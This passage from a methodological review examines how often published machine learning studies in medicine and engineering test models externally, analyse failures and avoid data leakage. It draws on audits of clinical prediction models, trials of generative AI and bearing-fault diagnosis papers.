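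Reviewers also disagree about whether testing on later data counts as external. If a model were built on a hospital's records from 2015 to 2020 and tested on its records from 2021, Wang and colleagues would call the test external only if the researchers had collected the 2021 data separately, rather than splitting one dataset. Suleiman and colleagues had a separate category for later calendar periods, so they would not have included the study in their 21. None of their 169 studies fell into that category. That count may be slightly too low, because their categories add up to exactly 169, so a study that tested at another hospital in later years would probably appear only under its location.

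Some counts also appear to contain coding errors. Brak and colleagues list one study as an example of external validation but mark it "no" for external validation elsewhere. For two of Wang and colleagues' 22 studies, the only method listed beside "external validation" is cross-validation. This is an internal test, because it repeatedly splits one dataset into training and test parts. Without those two studies, the share falls from 27% to 24%. The mental health count is the least reliable. Caragață and colleagues report external validation in 3 of 44 classification studies (7%) but also say that 23% of studies had validation in independent cohorts, without explaining the difference. Several of their other percentages fit a total of 59 studies better than the stated 71. External tests still seem to have been uncommon in this field, but the 7% figure is not reliable.

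The breast cancer studies were externally tested more often (25 of 51). Across tasks, the rate of external testing rises with the share of studies that had data from several centres (32% for finding cells, 61% for survival and 71% for treatment response). Researchers who already work with other hospitals can more easily set aside one hospital's data for testing. Easy access to public data doesn't seem to be the reason, since public data were most common in studies that find or classify cells (12 of 19), which had the lowest rate of external testing, and only one of the 14 treatment studies used any. With so few studies, though, the differences between tasks are uncertain. The 95% interval for 6 of 19 runs from about 15% to 54%, and for 11 of 18 from about 39% to 80%.

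Testing a model on external data doesn't help if the model was built for the wrong task. In 122 of the 169 chronic kidney disease studies, the model recognised disease that was already present, using measurements taken at about the same time as the diagnosis. Doctors diagnose the disease largely from blood and urine tests, so a model given those results can partly reconstruct the diagnosis from the definition of the disease. It would probably score well at a second hospital too, because doctors there use the same definition. Only 46 studies clearly predicted something that had not yet happened, such as kidney failure, although many of the others also used the word "prediction".

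### Larger audits and change over time

Reviews that span many specialties are older. *Design Characteristics of Studies Reporting the Performance of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Diagnostic Analysis of Medical Images* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2019) found external validation in 31 of 516 studies published in 2018 (6%). *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models developed using supervised machine learning techniques* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2021) covered prediction models from all fields of medicine. The 152 studies it reviewed, from 2018 and 2019, reported 152 newly built models and only 19 external validations.

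The difference between 6% in 2018 and 19% in the brain tumour review is not good evidence of a rise, because the two teams covered different tasks and applied their own rules. The brain tumour figure would be 9% or less if it covered only tests at independent hospitals. Measuring a trend would require applying one definition to papers from each year, and none of the six reviews in the table reports its count that way.

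Rates of testing on new patients are low even in recent work. About 80% of the brain tumour studies and two thirds of the chronic kidney disease studies appeared in 2024 or later.

Pinto Neto and Pinho checked whether their choice of well-cited papers had distorted the results by comparing the abstracts of the 377 records they selected with those of 1,669 they did not. External validation appeared in 2.7% of the selected abstracts and 2.5% of the others. Since abstracts mention only a minority of external tests, this rules out a large difference between the two groups but not a moderate one.

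### Tests that change one condition

When a model does worse at a second hospital, researchers often can't tell why, because the patients, equipment and staff all differ at once. A direct test of distribution shift deliberately changes one condition, for example by adding noise to the scans or lowering their resolution. A hospital with an old scanner would learn more from such a test than from a single score measured at a hospital with a new scanner.

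Brak and colleagues reviewed 213 studies using a form with fields for how much performance models lost under noise, under lower resolution and under a change of domain, such as a different scanner or institution. All three fields were empty for every study.

No study in the review reported the size of the loss in any of the three forms counted (noise, resolution and domain), but at least one ran a related test that the count leaves out. It measured how well a model's outline of a tumour overlapped with the reference outline, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.901 with all the usual types of MRI image and 0.688 when one type, called FLAIR, was missing. Replacing the missing image with an artificial one raised the score to 0.873. This is useful evidence about changed conditions because hospitals do not always acquire every type of image.

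Dunenova and colleagues report a much higher figure for a related practice. Laboratories stain tissue differently and use different slide scanners, which changes the colours in the images. In 36 of the 51 breast cancer studies (71%), authors had "assessed or mitigated" this variation. The share that checked whether the model works on slides from another laboratory could be far below 71%, because authors can mitigate the variation without such a check, by adjusting the colours of all images to a common standard before training.

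For forecasting models, the most important test is on patients from a later period. A model that predicts kidney failure five years ahead must be trained on patients who began treatment at least five years ago, and treatment may have changed since. Some of the 46 forecasting studies tested their models at other hospitals, but none tested them separately on a later period.

### How well authors report the tests they run

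External validation is of limited use to a hospital if the paper doesn't explain who the patients were or how often the model missed a case. Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, examined 53 studies of models that predict how COVID-19 patients will fare. Because they included only studies that reported development, internal validation and external validation, their sample can show how well such studies are reported but not how common external validation is.

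The 53 studies were poorly reported. They described 71 models, and for 37 it was unclear how the researchers recruited the patients for development and internal validation. For 39 models, the authors gave no sensitivity from the external test, so a hospital could not tell what share of severe cases the model would catch. No study fully reported how its authors chose the sample size.

Mean adherence to the reporting checklists was 28.4% for machine learning models and 38.1% for conventional statistical models, a difference of 9.7 points (95% interval 4.1 to 15.4). Partheniadis and colleagues scored the conventional models against the original TRIPOD checklist and the machine learning models against TRIPOD+AI. This avoided scoring conventional models on items that didn't apply to them, but it makes the two averages hard to compare, because TRIPOD+AI is longer and many of its additions are unrelated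 to AI.

The original list has 37 sub-items and TRIPOD+AI has 52. Imagine two papers that each report the same 14 details, all of them on both lists:

conventional model: 14 / 37 = 38%

machine learning model: 14 / 52 = 27%

The real lists don't nest this neatly, but the example shows that equally complete papers could have a gap of about the observed size. The machine learning authors also couldn't have followed their checklist, TRIPOD+AI, because it appeared in April 2024 and all 53 studies date from 2020 to 2023.

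Comparing only the items that the lists share would be fairer. One is an informative title, which 29% of the 31 conventional studies (95% interval 16% to 47%) and 14% of the 22 machine learning studies (5% to 33%) had. The machine learning studies again did worse, but the intervals overlap widely. The difference between the two averages is weak evidence that machine learning papers were worse reported, though they may well have been.

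Both averages are also low partly because of the scoring rule. A study received credit for an item only if it reported every applicable part. If an item has five parts and authors report each part 80% of the time, independently of the others, they will get credit for the item only 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time. Dunenova and colleagues also applied TRIPOD+AI, but marked each item as reported, not reported or not applicable, and found most items in more than 70% of the breast cancer studies they reviewed. Cancer researchers are unlikely to report that much better than COVID-19 researchers. A bank or hospital needs to know how reviewers scored partial answers before it can interpret an adherence figure.

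### How far risk-of-bias ratings depend on the rule and the rater

Many reviews also rate each study's risk of bias, and the ratings look poor. Pinto Neto and Pinho rated 259 of their 264 Parkinson's studies (98%) at high risk, using an adapted version of PROBAST. One unfavourable answer puts a study in that group, and they included a question on whether the model had an external test. Without that question, the share at high risk falls to 81%. Without the question on sample size as well, it falls to 45%, and most of the other studies become "unclear" because they omit too much for a reviewer to judge.

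PROBAST includes a question on whether a study had a reasonable number of participants but sets no threshold, so the answer can depend heavily on the reviewer's rule. Pinto Neto and Pinho first used simple numerical bands. During revision they wrote a more detailed rule that took account of the type of model, and applied it to the same papers. The new answer matched the old one for only 146 of the 264 studies (55%), and 88 of the 118 changes moved a study into a stricter category.

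The largest group of changes, 61, concerned deep neural networks trained directly on signals or images from fewer than 500 people. These studies had often passed under the old bands, but under the new rule their samples counted as probably too small. Holding such networks to a separate standard mattered more than the exact cut-off. The number of inadequate samples was 155 with a cut-off of 250 participants, 162 with 500 and 167 with 1,000.

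This 55% does not measure agreement between two people, which was 94% when both reviewers independently applied the new rule to 31 studies. The reviewers agreed less often with the automated version of the rule (65% and 71%), mainly because the software had recorded participant numbers that the articles did not support. They then reread 71 studies in which a single wrong number could change the answer, and changed 29 answers, 27 of them to a stricter one.

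On the same 31 studies, the two reviewers gave identical answers to individual PROBAST questions only 53% of the time. Many of the differences were between "no" and "probably no", which lead to the same rating, and the reviewers agreed 85% of the time on whether an answer indicated a risk. Their overall ratings matched for 30 of the 31 studies (97%), but chance alone would give about 96% agreement if both rated 98% of studies as high risk.

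Wang and colleagues give better evidence on how often raters agree, because they report agreement before discussion for a larger set of 74 studies. Two reviewers gave the same rating for the analysis in 87% of studies, but for the choice of participants in only 47%. The reviewers settled their differences by discussion, so the published ratings don't show how often they first disagreed. A hospital comparing a study's participants with its own patients should therefore use the paper's description of the participants rather than the rating.

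### One external test or repeated local tests

All of these counts are based on the assumption that every paper should include external validation, which some researchers think is the wrong goal. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) argue in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning in health care* that a model can be worth using at the hospital that built it even if it fails elsewhere, because medical practice differs between hospitals and a model that exploits local habits may serve local patients well.

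In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue that one good result elsewhere doesn't show that a model is fit for general use, because patients and measurement methods differ between hospitals and change over time. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) go further in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*. They want each hospital to test a model on its own patients before using it and at intervals afterwards.

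A simple calculation supports much of this. Suppose that a model's sensitivity varies between hospitals with a standard deviation τ of 5 percentage points, and that large external tests at k hospitals average 80%. If those hospitals are a fair sample, the 95% range for the sensitivity at a new hospital is about

80% ± 1.96 × τ × √(1 + 1/k)

A local test on n patients who have the disease has a sampling error of about ±1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / n). If it also gives 80%, the ranges are:

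| Evidence available to the new hospital | Likely sensitivity there |
|---|---|
| One large test at another hospital | 66% to 94% |
| Large tests at 20 other hospitals | 70% to 90% |
| A local test on 64 patients with the disease | 70% to 90% |
| Tests at 20 other hospitals and the local test | 73% to 87% |

One external test leaves a wide range. Adding 19 more narrows it only slightly, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from real differences between hospitals, which testing elsewhere can't remove. A modest local test does as well as all 20 external tests. A single external test is less useful than the table suggests, because one result gives no information about τ, and the hospital can't calculate the range without it.

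Local testing can't simply replace external validation. If 5% of patients have the disease, a hospital must confirm whether about 1,280 patients have it to find 64 who do. A small hospital may need years to collect that many, and by then the model or the patients may have changed. Published tests from other hospitals let it start with a narrower range of estimates for the model's performance and learn more from the few cases it has.

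External tests are also useful for ruling out models. A hospital can't try every published model on its own patients, and a clear failure elsewhere is a good reason to drop one early. Models that score well because of data leakage or quirks of one dataset are especially likely to fail on outside data, whereas a careless local test can repeat the original mistake. Van Calster and colleagues want more external validation, in more places, with attention to how much the results vary.

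The critics are right that a hospital should not treat one external test as permission to use a model, and that it should test the model locally and repeat the test. Their suggestion that papers can do without external validation is less convincing. The low counts still matter, because a hospital has little reason to spend effort testing a model locally if the model has never been tested externally.

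Local testing also requires a copy of the model, which many papers do not provide. Authors shared code in 22 of the 51 breast cancer studies. Fewer shared the trained model. Among studies that find or classify cells, a third of those where this applied shared it, compared with 7% of studies that predict response to treatment and none that predict survival or recurrence. With only the code, a hospital would have to train a new model on its own data, and the published test results would not apply to that model.

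## Medical trials and language model studies: how often failures are analysed

External validation can show that a model misses 8% of fractures on a hospital's X-rays. The hospital also needs a failure analysis to learn which fractures the model misses, whether doctors catch them, and what happens to patients when they don't.

Kale, Hogg and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, define the main terms in their plan for a review of randomised trials. An AI error is any inaccurate output. A failure mode is a tendency to malfunction under particular conditions, which makes similar errors recur. Patient harm is injury or damage to someone's health. Many errors do no harm because a doctor notices them in time, so a useful failure analysis follows errors all the way to the patient. It covers:

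- the kinds of error, such as missed fractures, false alarms and scans the system couldn't process
- the patients or conditions with more errors than average
- how serious each kind of error would be if nobody noticed it
- how often clinicians acted on a wrong output, and how often they overruled it
- the harm patients suffered, compared with patients treated without the system

Suppose a system reads the X-rays of 1,000 people with broken bones. In 60 of them the fracture is badly displaced, meaning the pieces of bone have moved well out of position.

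| | Patients | Found | Missed | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other fractures | 940 | 893 | 47 | 95% |
| Badly displaced fractures | 60 | 27 | 33 | 45% |
| All fractures | 1,000 | 920 | 80 | 92% |

A paper could correctly report that the system finds 92% of fractures, although it misses more than half of the worst ones. Kale and colleagues give missed displaced fractures as an example of "inhuman errors", which a doctor would be unlikely to make. The 33 misses may do little damage if a doctor looks at every X-ray straight away, but if the hospital uses the system to decide which X-rays can wait until morning, 33 people with severe injuries will wait.

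### Randomised trials of generative AI

Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) made the most recent count of how often trials report such analyses, in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*. They searched three databases for trials, published from 2022 to 3 April 2026, of systems that generate new text or images for a medical purpose. They found 74 reports of 73 trials, with 24,150 participants and a median of 100. All but one of the reports concerned a language model. The most common use was giving laypeople medical information (33 reports), followed by mental health support (14), helping clinicians with decisions (14) and paperwork (12). In 17 reports, participants worked on written or staged cases instead of real care, so these trials could reveal errors but not harm to patients.

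Two reviewers independently rated each report on the 14 AI items in CONSORT-AI, after turning each item into a set of questions. To meet item 19, on performance errors, a report had to explain how the researchers identified errors, describe the errors, discuss their implications and say how the researchers reduced the risk. A report could also meet the item by explaining why there was no analysis. Of the 74 reports, 27 (36.5%) met the item. This figure could overstate or understate how many reports analysed failures, because it would include a report that only gave a reason for having no analysis and exclude one that analysed errors in detail but didn't discuss reducing risk.

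Reports that cited the CONSORT-AI checklist did not clearly do better on item 19 than other reports, but only nine cited it, so the comparison could easily miss a real difference. Results on the item also did not clearly differ by year, region or type of user.

None of the 72 reports to which the item applied fully described how the researchers handled poor-quality or missing input data. The strict rule, which had up to eight questions to satisfy, explains little of this result. When Ko and colleagues gave credit for partial answers, the average report still satisfied only 5.3% of the applicable questions.

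Ko and colleagues think the item is partly to blame, because the checklist's writers had scans and similar data in mind. Researchers can set a minimum resolution for a scan before a trial starts, but in most of these trials the input was whatever someone typed. A person asking a chatbot about painkillers may not mention that they take blood thinners, and no automatic quality check will detect the omission. Ko and colleagues also cite research in which language models' accuracy varied by 8% to 50% with the wording of a query, and by 5% to 18% with the order of the same information.

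Revising the item seems sensible, but even without a revision, researchers could have saved the conversations and counted how often users left out something that would have changed the advice. A hospital that wants to offer a chatbot to patients may find that count more useful than the chatbot's accuracy on complete, well-written questions.

Even a thorough failure analysis applies only to the system tested, and just 17 reports (23%) fully identified the version. The model's settings also matter. Ko and colleagues describe a simulation in which researchers gave GPT-4o four emergency cases, 250 times each, at five settings of "temperature", which controls how much a model's answers vary. When the cases included physical examination findings, the model's leading diagnosis was right every time at the lowest setting and 89.4% of the time at a setting of 1.0. A hospital that didn't know which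 setting a trial used could therefore get errors that didn't occur in the trial.

### Other trial reviews

*Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* (Zhong, Zhu and Huang, 2025) reviewed 19 published trials and 21 trial protocols (plans published before the results), from a search that ran to November 2024. The researchers rated the protocols against SPIRIT-AI, the protocol counterpart of CONSORT-AI. *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care* (Plana, Shung and colleagues, 2022) covered 41 trials published up to October 2021. Most of these were already in print or under review when CONSORT-AI appeared in September 2020, so they could hardly have followed it.

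| Review | What it covered | Met the item on performance errors |
|---|---|---|
| Plana and colleagues | 41 trials, all medical fields | 3 (7%) |
| Zhong and colleagues | 19 trials in primary care | 2 (11%) |
| Zhong and colleagues | 21 protocols in primary care | 5 (24%) |
| Ko and colleagues | 74 reports on generative AI | 27 (36.5%) |

The protocols suggest that many trial reports lack an error analysis because researchers never planned one. Only five of the 21 protocols included a plan to analyse errors or a reason for not doing so. If researchers usually analysed errors but lacked the space to report them, most protocols would include a plan for the analysis. This evidence is indirect, because only five trials had both a protocol and a published report in the review.

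The rise from 7% to 36.5% should not be read as progress. The review of 65 trials discussed earlier put the figure at 77%, even though its trials overlap in time with those of Plana and colleagues by about a year and endoscopy was the most common subject in both reviews. The trials are unlikely to differ enough to explain a gap of 70 points. Coding rules probably explain much of it, since the review of 65 trials counted the item as met whenever it did not apply. Ko and colleagues also cite a 2023 review of eye care trials that found no reported cases of performance errors.

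A given trial report probably won't contain a failure analysis that a hospital can use. These reviews don't show whether reporting has improved.

### Harm to patients

Trials are a good place to measure harm, because researchers know how many patients took part and can compare them with a group treated without the system. Incident reports from ordinary use usually lack both a patient count and a comparison group. According to *From model failure to system harm* (September 2026), there is still no single estimate of AI-related harm with a known number of patients as its denominator.

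*AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a review from October 2026, tabulates what 11 studies reported about safety. Two had planned in advance how to monitor adverse events, meaning unfavourable outcomes whatever their cause, and they relied mainly on patients' reports of side effects or on questionnaires. Three mentioned errors or malfunctions, mostly incidental ones such as poor images and software glitches. None reported how often clinicians agreed with the system or overrode it. Without that figure, a hospital can't tell whether patients were safe because the system was right or because doctors ignored it when it was wrong.

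Three of the 11 studies reported on harms, and none found a severe event caused by the AI. Small trials, however, are weak evidence that severe harms are rare. If n patients use a system and none suffers a given harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper 95% limit). The median trial in Ko and colleagues' review had 100 participants. If half of them used the AI and none suffered a severe harm, the upper limit would be 6%, or about one patient in 17.

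Kale and colleagues' planned review should be much more informative, because it covers how often errors and harms occur in all kinds of AI trials and how severe they are. They screened 11,913 papers, chose 423 for full reading and expected to finish the analysis in July 2024. The results do not seem to have appeared yet.

### Good reasons for having no error analysis

To count errors, researchers need a reference answer, and some trials have none. Kale and colleagues therefore separate diagnostic systems that researchers can check against a biopsy or a clinician's opinion from those they can't. They put treatment systems, such as dosing software and therapy chatbots, in a third group. It is often unclear what counts as an error for a therapy chatbot.

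Acting on a model's prediction can make it impossible to tell whether the prediction was right. Suppose a model predicts that a patient will develop sepsis, doctors give antibiotics, and the patient stays well. The records look the same whether the prediction was wrong or the antibiotics prevented sepsis.

A trial can also be too small to analyse failures reliably. A trial with 100 fracture patients would include about six with badly displaced fractures. If the system found three of the six, the 95% interval for its sensitivity in this group would run from 19% to 81%. Researchers could reasonably do that analysis on a larger set of stored X-rays and use the trial to test whether patients do better overall. The trial's main comparison already includes the effect of the system's errors on patients, although it can't show which errors mattered.

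Researchers without a reference answer still have plenty to report:

- Specialists who don't know which group a patient was in can review a random sample of outputs and mark the dangerous ones.
- Researchers can count crashes, missing outputs and occasions when a clinician overruled the system.
- They can record adverse events in the same way in both groups. Kale and colleagues give the example of a questionnaire for people who have used a mental health chatbot.
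- Some designs create a reference answer. In a tandem trial of colonoscopy, each patient has two examinations in a row, so the second can reveal growths that the first missed.

Good reasons for omitting an analysis can't explain most of the gaps in the generative AI trials. Under Ko and colleagues' rule, a report could meet item 19 by giving its reason in a sentence. The 47 reports that did not meet the item had neither a complete analysis nor an adequate explanation.

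### Studies that test language models on medical tasks

Most studies of medical language models score a model's answers to questions or cases rather than testing it in a trial. Researchers can repeat a question, change a detail or test thousands of cases without putting anyone at risk, so they have fewer excuses for leaving out a failure analysis.

Four recent reviews count related practices in different sets of studies. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* (2025) covers eye care, and *Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics* (2026) covers children's medicine. *Improving Large Language Model Applications in the Medical and Nursing Domains* (2025) covers systems that look up documents before answering. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) covers studies in which people rated a model's answers to health questions.

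| Subject | Studies | Practice | Studies with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye care | 187 | Testing on real patient data | 45 (24%) |
| | | Measuring calibration or uncertainty | 5 (3%) |
| Children's medicine | 40 | Analysing errors | 12 (30%) |
| | | Comparing subgroups | 2 (5%) |
| | | Analysing fairness between patient groups | 1 (2.5%) |
| Systems that look up documents | 67 | Focusing on patient safety | 1 (1%) |
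| | | Considering fairness | 2 (3%) |
| Human ratings of answers | 71 | Rating the potential for harm | 12 (17%) |

The 24% for real patient data is a minimum. Another 48 of the eye care studies (26%) did not describe their data well enough for the reviewers to tell whether it came from real patients, so the true share could be as high as 50%. The remaining 94 studies used invented patients or questions that involved no patient, such as general questions about eye disease. These test questions usually contain all the information needed to answer them, whereas real records have gaps, contradictions and irrelevant detail. Analysing a model's errors on the questions may therefore be of little help in predicting its errors on real records.

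In *Testing and Evaluation of Generative Large Language Models*, Du, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reviewed only studies that used real health records. They screened 14,420 articles, excluded 10,104 for not applying a generative model to such records, and kept 196. These numbers don't show what share of medical studies use real data, because the search also found articles unrelated to healthcare. But 196 studies is little evidence for the whole of medicine, and 51 of them were in radiology.

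Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct, so a doctor can concentrate on checking the less confident ones. Accuracy alone does not help the doctor decide which answers to check. Of the 187 eye care studies, 176 measured accuracy and only five measured calibration or uncertainty.

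Yang and colleagues found that raters judged whether answers could cause harm in 10 of 45 studies on public health (22%) but only 2 of 26 on clinical care (8%), even though a wrong answer in clinical care may lead directly to a wrong prescription. With so few studies, the difference could be due to chance, but both shares are low given that raters were already reading the answers and could have scored harm at the same time.

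Studies also need to rate enough answers to detect harm. If one answer in 50 is dangerous, a sample of 20 has a 67% chance of containing none. Automatic scoring would make larger tests cheap, but Du and colleagues found 35 automatic measures of text quality in use and none that strongly tracked expert judgement. Only three of the studies they reviewed had tested this. For now, finding dangerous answers depends on experts reading a lot of text.

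### Trials that never report results

The studies discussed so far were all published. To find unpublished ones as well, Maru, Kuwatsuru and colleagues (2025), in *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care*, took AI studies from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers record studies and can post results. They then searched the registry and two publication databases for the studies' findings.

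Of 316 studies that ended before 2021, 65 (21%) disclosed results within three years. Randomised trials disclosed results more often (27 of 74, or 36.5%). The figure for error analysis in Ko and colleagues' review is also 27 of 74, but this is a coincidence, as the trials are different.

The true disclosure rate is probably higher. Maru and colleagues matched papers to studies by registry number and required an AI term in fields such as the title, abstract or keywords, so they would have missed any paper that lacked either. They also included studies that used AI only as a research method, which are less relevant to whether AI systems fail in patient care.

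AI trials do not seem to be published less often than other trials. Maru and colleagues cite a 2003 study of trials approved at a Spanish hospital, which found that 31% had appeared in a journal within three years. The share for randomised AI trials was also 31%, counting only journal articles.

Missing results make failures look rarer than they are only if failed trials are less likely to be reported. Suppose that 30 of the 74 randomised trials failed and 44 succeeded, and that researchers reported 22 of the successes and five of the failures. A reader would then see failures in 5 of 27 trials (19%), although the true share was 41%. If researchers had reported both kinds at the same rate, the reader would see about 11 failures among the 27, which is close to the true share despite the smaller sample.

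Maru and colleagues can't say which of these is closer to the truth, because nobody outside the research teams knows how the undisclosed trials ended. Zhong and colleagues provide a little evidence that negative results aren't all suppressed. Eight of their 19 published primary care trials (42%) had a negative result on the main outcome, but the number of negative trials that went unpublished is unknown.

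Before buying a particular product, a hospital can search the registry for trials of it, see which ones ended years ago without results, and ask the manufacturer for those results instead of relying on these averages.

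## Engineering papers: data splits, baselines and tests under new conditions

In a factory, a model may have to work on new parts or machines, just as a medical model has to work on new patients. Researchers have looked most closely at how papers handle this in one narrow field, the diagnosis of faults in bearings. A bearing lets a shaft turn on balls or rollers held between two rings. A ball that rolls over a damaged spot makes a small knock, so a vibration sensor can pick up the damage before the bearing fails. Researchers train models to tell from the vibration whether a bearing is damaged and, if so, whether the damage is on the inner ring, the outer ring or a ball.

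### Why a random split misleads

In the most widely used public dataset, from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU), each recording lasts about ten seconds, usually with 12,000 readings a second. Researchers cut the recordings into short windows of, say, one second and treat each window as a separate example, which gives them many more examples without adding any bearings.

Suppose a laboratory has ten bearings, five healthy and five faulty, and cuts 100 windows from each bearing's vibration recording. A random 80/20 split puts about 80 windows from each bearing in the training set and 20 in the test set. Each bearing also has its own vibration signature, unrelated to any fault, so a model can learn which signatures belong to the faulty bearings. It would then classify every test window correctly without learning what a fault looks like, but it would do no better than chance on a new bearing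 in a factory.

Splitting the data by operating condition doesn't solve this. If the laboratory ran each bearing at five loads, it could train a model on four loads and test it on the fifth. All ten bearings would still be in both the training and test sets, even though this looks like a test under distribution shift.

| Split | Training set | Test set | Bearings in both | Score of a model that only recognises bearings |
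|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 800 windows from 10 bearings | 200 windows from the same 10 | 10 | 100% |
| By load | 800 windows at four loads | 200 windows at the fifth load | 10 | Up to 100% |
| By bearing | 800 windows from 8 bearings | 200 windows from the other 2 | 0 | 50% |

The score in the second row depends on how much of a bearing's signature remains when the load changes. The third row assumes one healthy and one faulty test bearing, so all 200 windows come from two bearings, and one unusual bearing could change the result a lot. Researchers can reduce this problem by repeating the test with different pairs, of which there are 25.

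### How bearing papers split their data

Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, cite two earlier reviews. The first covered studies from 2008 to 2020 and found that nearly all had designs open to this error, including 40 of the 41 that used the CWRU data. The second examined 55 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found a rigorous split in only six. Vieira and colleagues say these reviews found problems in over 90% of papers, which is right for the CWRU count and the later review combined (89 of 96, or 93%), but the later review alone gives 89%.

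They then looked at papers from 2025. They searched one journal, *Mechanical Systems and Signal Processing*, found 195 papers, and randomly chose ten that trained and tested a model on a single dataset. They added eight papers from other journals.

| How the paper split its data | Ten random papers from one journal | Eight papers from other journals |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 5 |
| By operating condition | 6 | 3 |
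| Not stated | 1 | 0 |
| By bearing | 0 | 0 |

Seventeen of the 18 papers reported results of 97% or higher, and five reported 100%.

None of the ten randomly chosen papers split by bearing, which is enough to show that this is not the usual practice in this journal. If half of the eligible papers did it, a random ten would include none only about once in 1,000 draws. But the sample is too small to show whether practice has changed. If 11% of papers still split properly, the share found in the review of 2020 to 2024, a random ten would include none almost a third of the time. The other eight papers were not randomly chosen, so they can't help answer this.

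The selection also left out papers that train a model on one test rig and test it on another. These are the most likely to test a model on a new machine, although Vieira and colleagues say there are few of them.

### The same model on leaky and clean tests

Several teams showed that accuracy drops from nearly 100% to around 40–60% when researchers split the data by bearing, so that no bearing appears in both the training and test sets. But holding out bearings also leaves fewer to train on, which makes a model worse even without leakage. Vieira and colleagues later separated this effect from that of leakage by training a model once and changing only the test set.

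They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random example with a given fault than to a random example without it. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. The table shows the average AUROC over fault types for a neural network whose input was the vibration strength at each frequency.

| Dataset | Bearings not used in training | Training bearings in a different condition | Unused part of the training recordings |
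|---|---|---|---|
| University of Ottawa | 90% | 94% | 100% |
| Paderborn University | 61% | 92% | 100% |
| CWRU | 64% | 100% | 100% |

The middle column matters most because half of the 18 papers from 2025 split their data by operating condition. On the Paderborn data, such a split makes a model look good when it is only slightly better than guessing. The effect seems small on the Ottawa data, partly because at most a third of the recordings in that test came from bearings also used in training. The "different condition" in the Ottawa test was more severe damage rather than a new load.

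Models can do better than 64% on CWRU, since each model in this experiment trained on only one bearing per type of fault. With more training bearings and tuned settings, the same kind of network reached 75% on new bearings. A random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees, reached 85%. The random forest beat the network on two of the four datasets tested this way and lost on the other two. A leaky test would hide such differences because nearly every method scores close to 100% on it, so an engineer could easily choose the wrong one.

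Even the better clean scores can mean so many false alarms that a maintenance team would soon learn to ignore the model. When Vieira and colleagues set their best Paderborn model to catch 90% of outer-ring faults, it also flagged 60% of the examples without one.

However, a few studies appear to have split by bearing and still reported strong results, including 98.3% accuracy in the study that introduced the Paderborn data. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce these results, and the reason is unclear.

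These papers split their data by operating condition and train on faulty recordings of the same bearings they test. One argument for this split is that a factory may monitor the same bearings for years under varying loads, but the factory would have no recordings of a bearing's fault before the fault developed.

Part of the problem is that the CWRU dataset has only one pair of healthy bearings, so a clean split leaves one for training and one for testing. A researcher who wants to show that a model can recognise healthy bearings in general needs a different dataset.

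### Leakage in other machine data

When data are recorded in sequence, a random split can put near-copies of training rows in the test set. In *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026), 45.8% of the test rows had a near-copy in the training set after a random split, almost always from a few rows away in the same file. Data from simulated grids had no near-copies, and holding out whole days lowered the scores by only 0.009 and 0.026. The effect of leakage depends on how alike neighbouring rows are, so a reader can't correct a published score by subtracting a standard amount.

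Leakage can also come from the choice of inputs. Qahtani (2026), in *A Leakage-Aware and Reproducible Evaluation Framework for Predictive Maintenance Classification*, used a dataset of 10,000 machine records, about 3.4% of them failures. Some columns give the type of failure, which nobody could know until the machine had failed, so Qahtani removed them. Leaky versions of the evaluation raised AUROC by up to 8 or 9 points. One experiment on one dataset doesn't show how many maintenance papers make this mistake.

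### Software defect papers that lack a test on unseen data

Bearing papers usually hold back some windows for testing, but some papers on software defects don't clearly hold back any data. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* searched Scopus for papers from 2019 to 2023 and found 7,375 documents. The auditors checked these in random order within each year until they had about 20 relevant papers per year, 101 in total. From the share of documents that qualified, they estimated that the literature contains about 1,585 such papers. Two people reviewed each of the 101 papers for nine issues.

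| Issue | Papers (of 101) |
|---|---|
| No link to code | 82 |
| Misleading performance measures | 68 |
| Average results without their spread | 59 |
| Behind a paywall | 50 |
| No comparison with guessing | 43 |
| Too little detail to reproduce the study | 42 |
| No link to the exact data | 34 |
| No clear test on unseen data | 31 |
| Many statistical tests without a correction | 18 |

Of the 31 papers without a clear test on unseen data, seven described their testing too vaguely to judge. The other 24 seem to have reported how well a model fits its training data, which is almost no evidence of how it would perform on new software. The 95% interval for the share of papers in this second group is about 17% to 33%.

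The other papers did not necessarily test their models under new conditions. The auditors recorded only whether a paper had any test on unseen data, and a test on a random tenth of the files from one program would count. They agree that testing a model on a different program from the one it was trained on, or on a later version of the same program, is closer to real use.

Of the 97 papers that classified code as defective or clean, 38 used plain accuracy, which is misleading when defects are rare. If 10% of a program's files have defects, a model that labels every file clean is 90% accurate but finds none of the defects.

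Only one of the 101 papers had none of the nine issues, though the list includes paywalls, which don't affect whether a test is sound. More worryingly, the number of issues per paper did not fall over the five years. Two papers contained garbled phrases such as "novel insects" for "new bugs", a common sign that someone has altered text to evade plagiarism checks. Both had passed peer review, and other researchers had cited them.

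### Security papers, where attackers change the data

Models that detect malicious software face distribution shift because attackers change their programs to avoid detection. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 papers from four leading security conferences over the previous ten years. They chose papers to represent the main topics rather than at random, and two reviewers checked each one for ten pitfalls.

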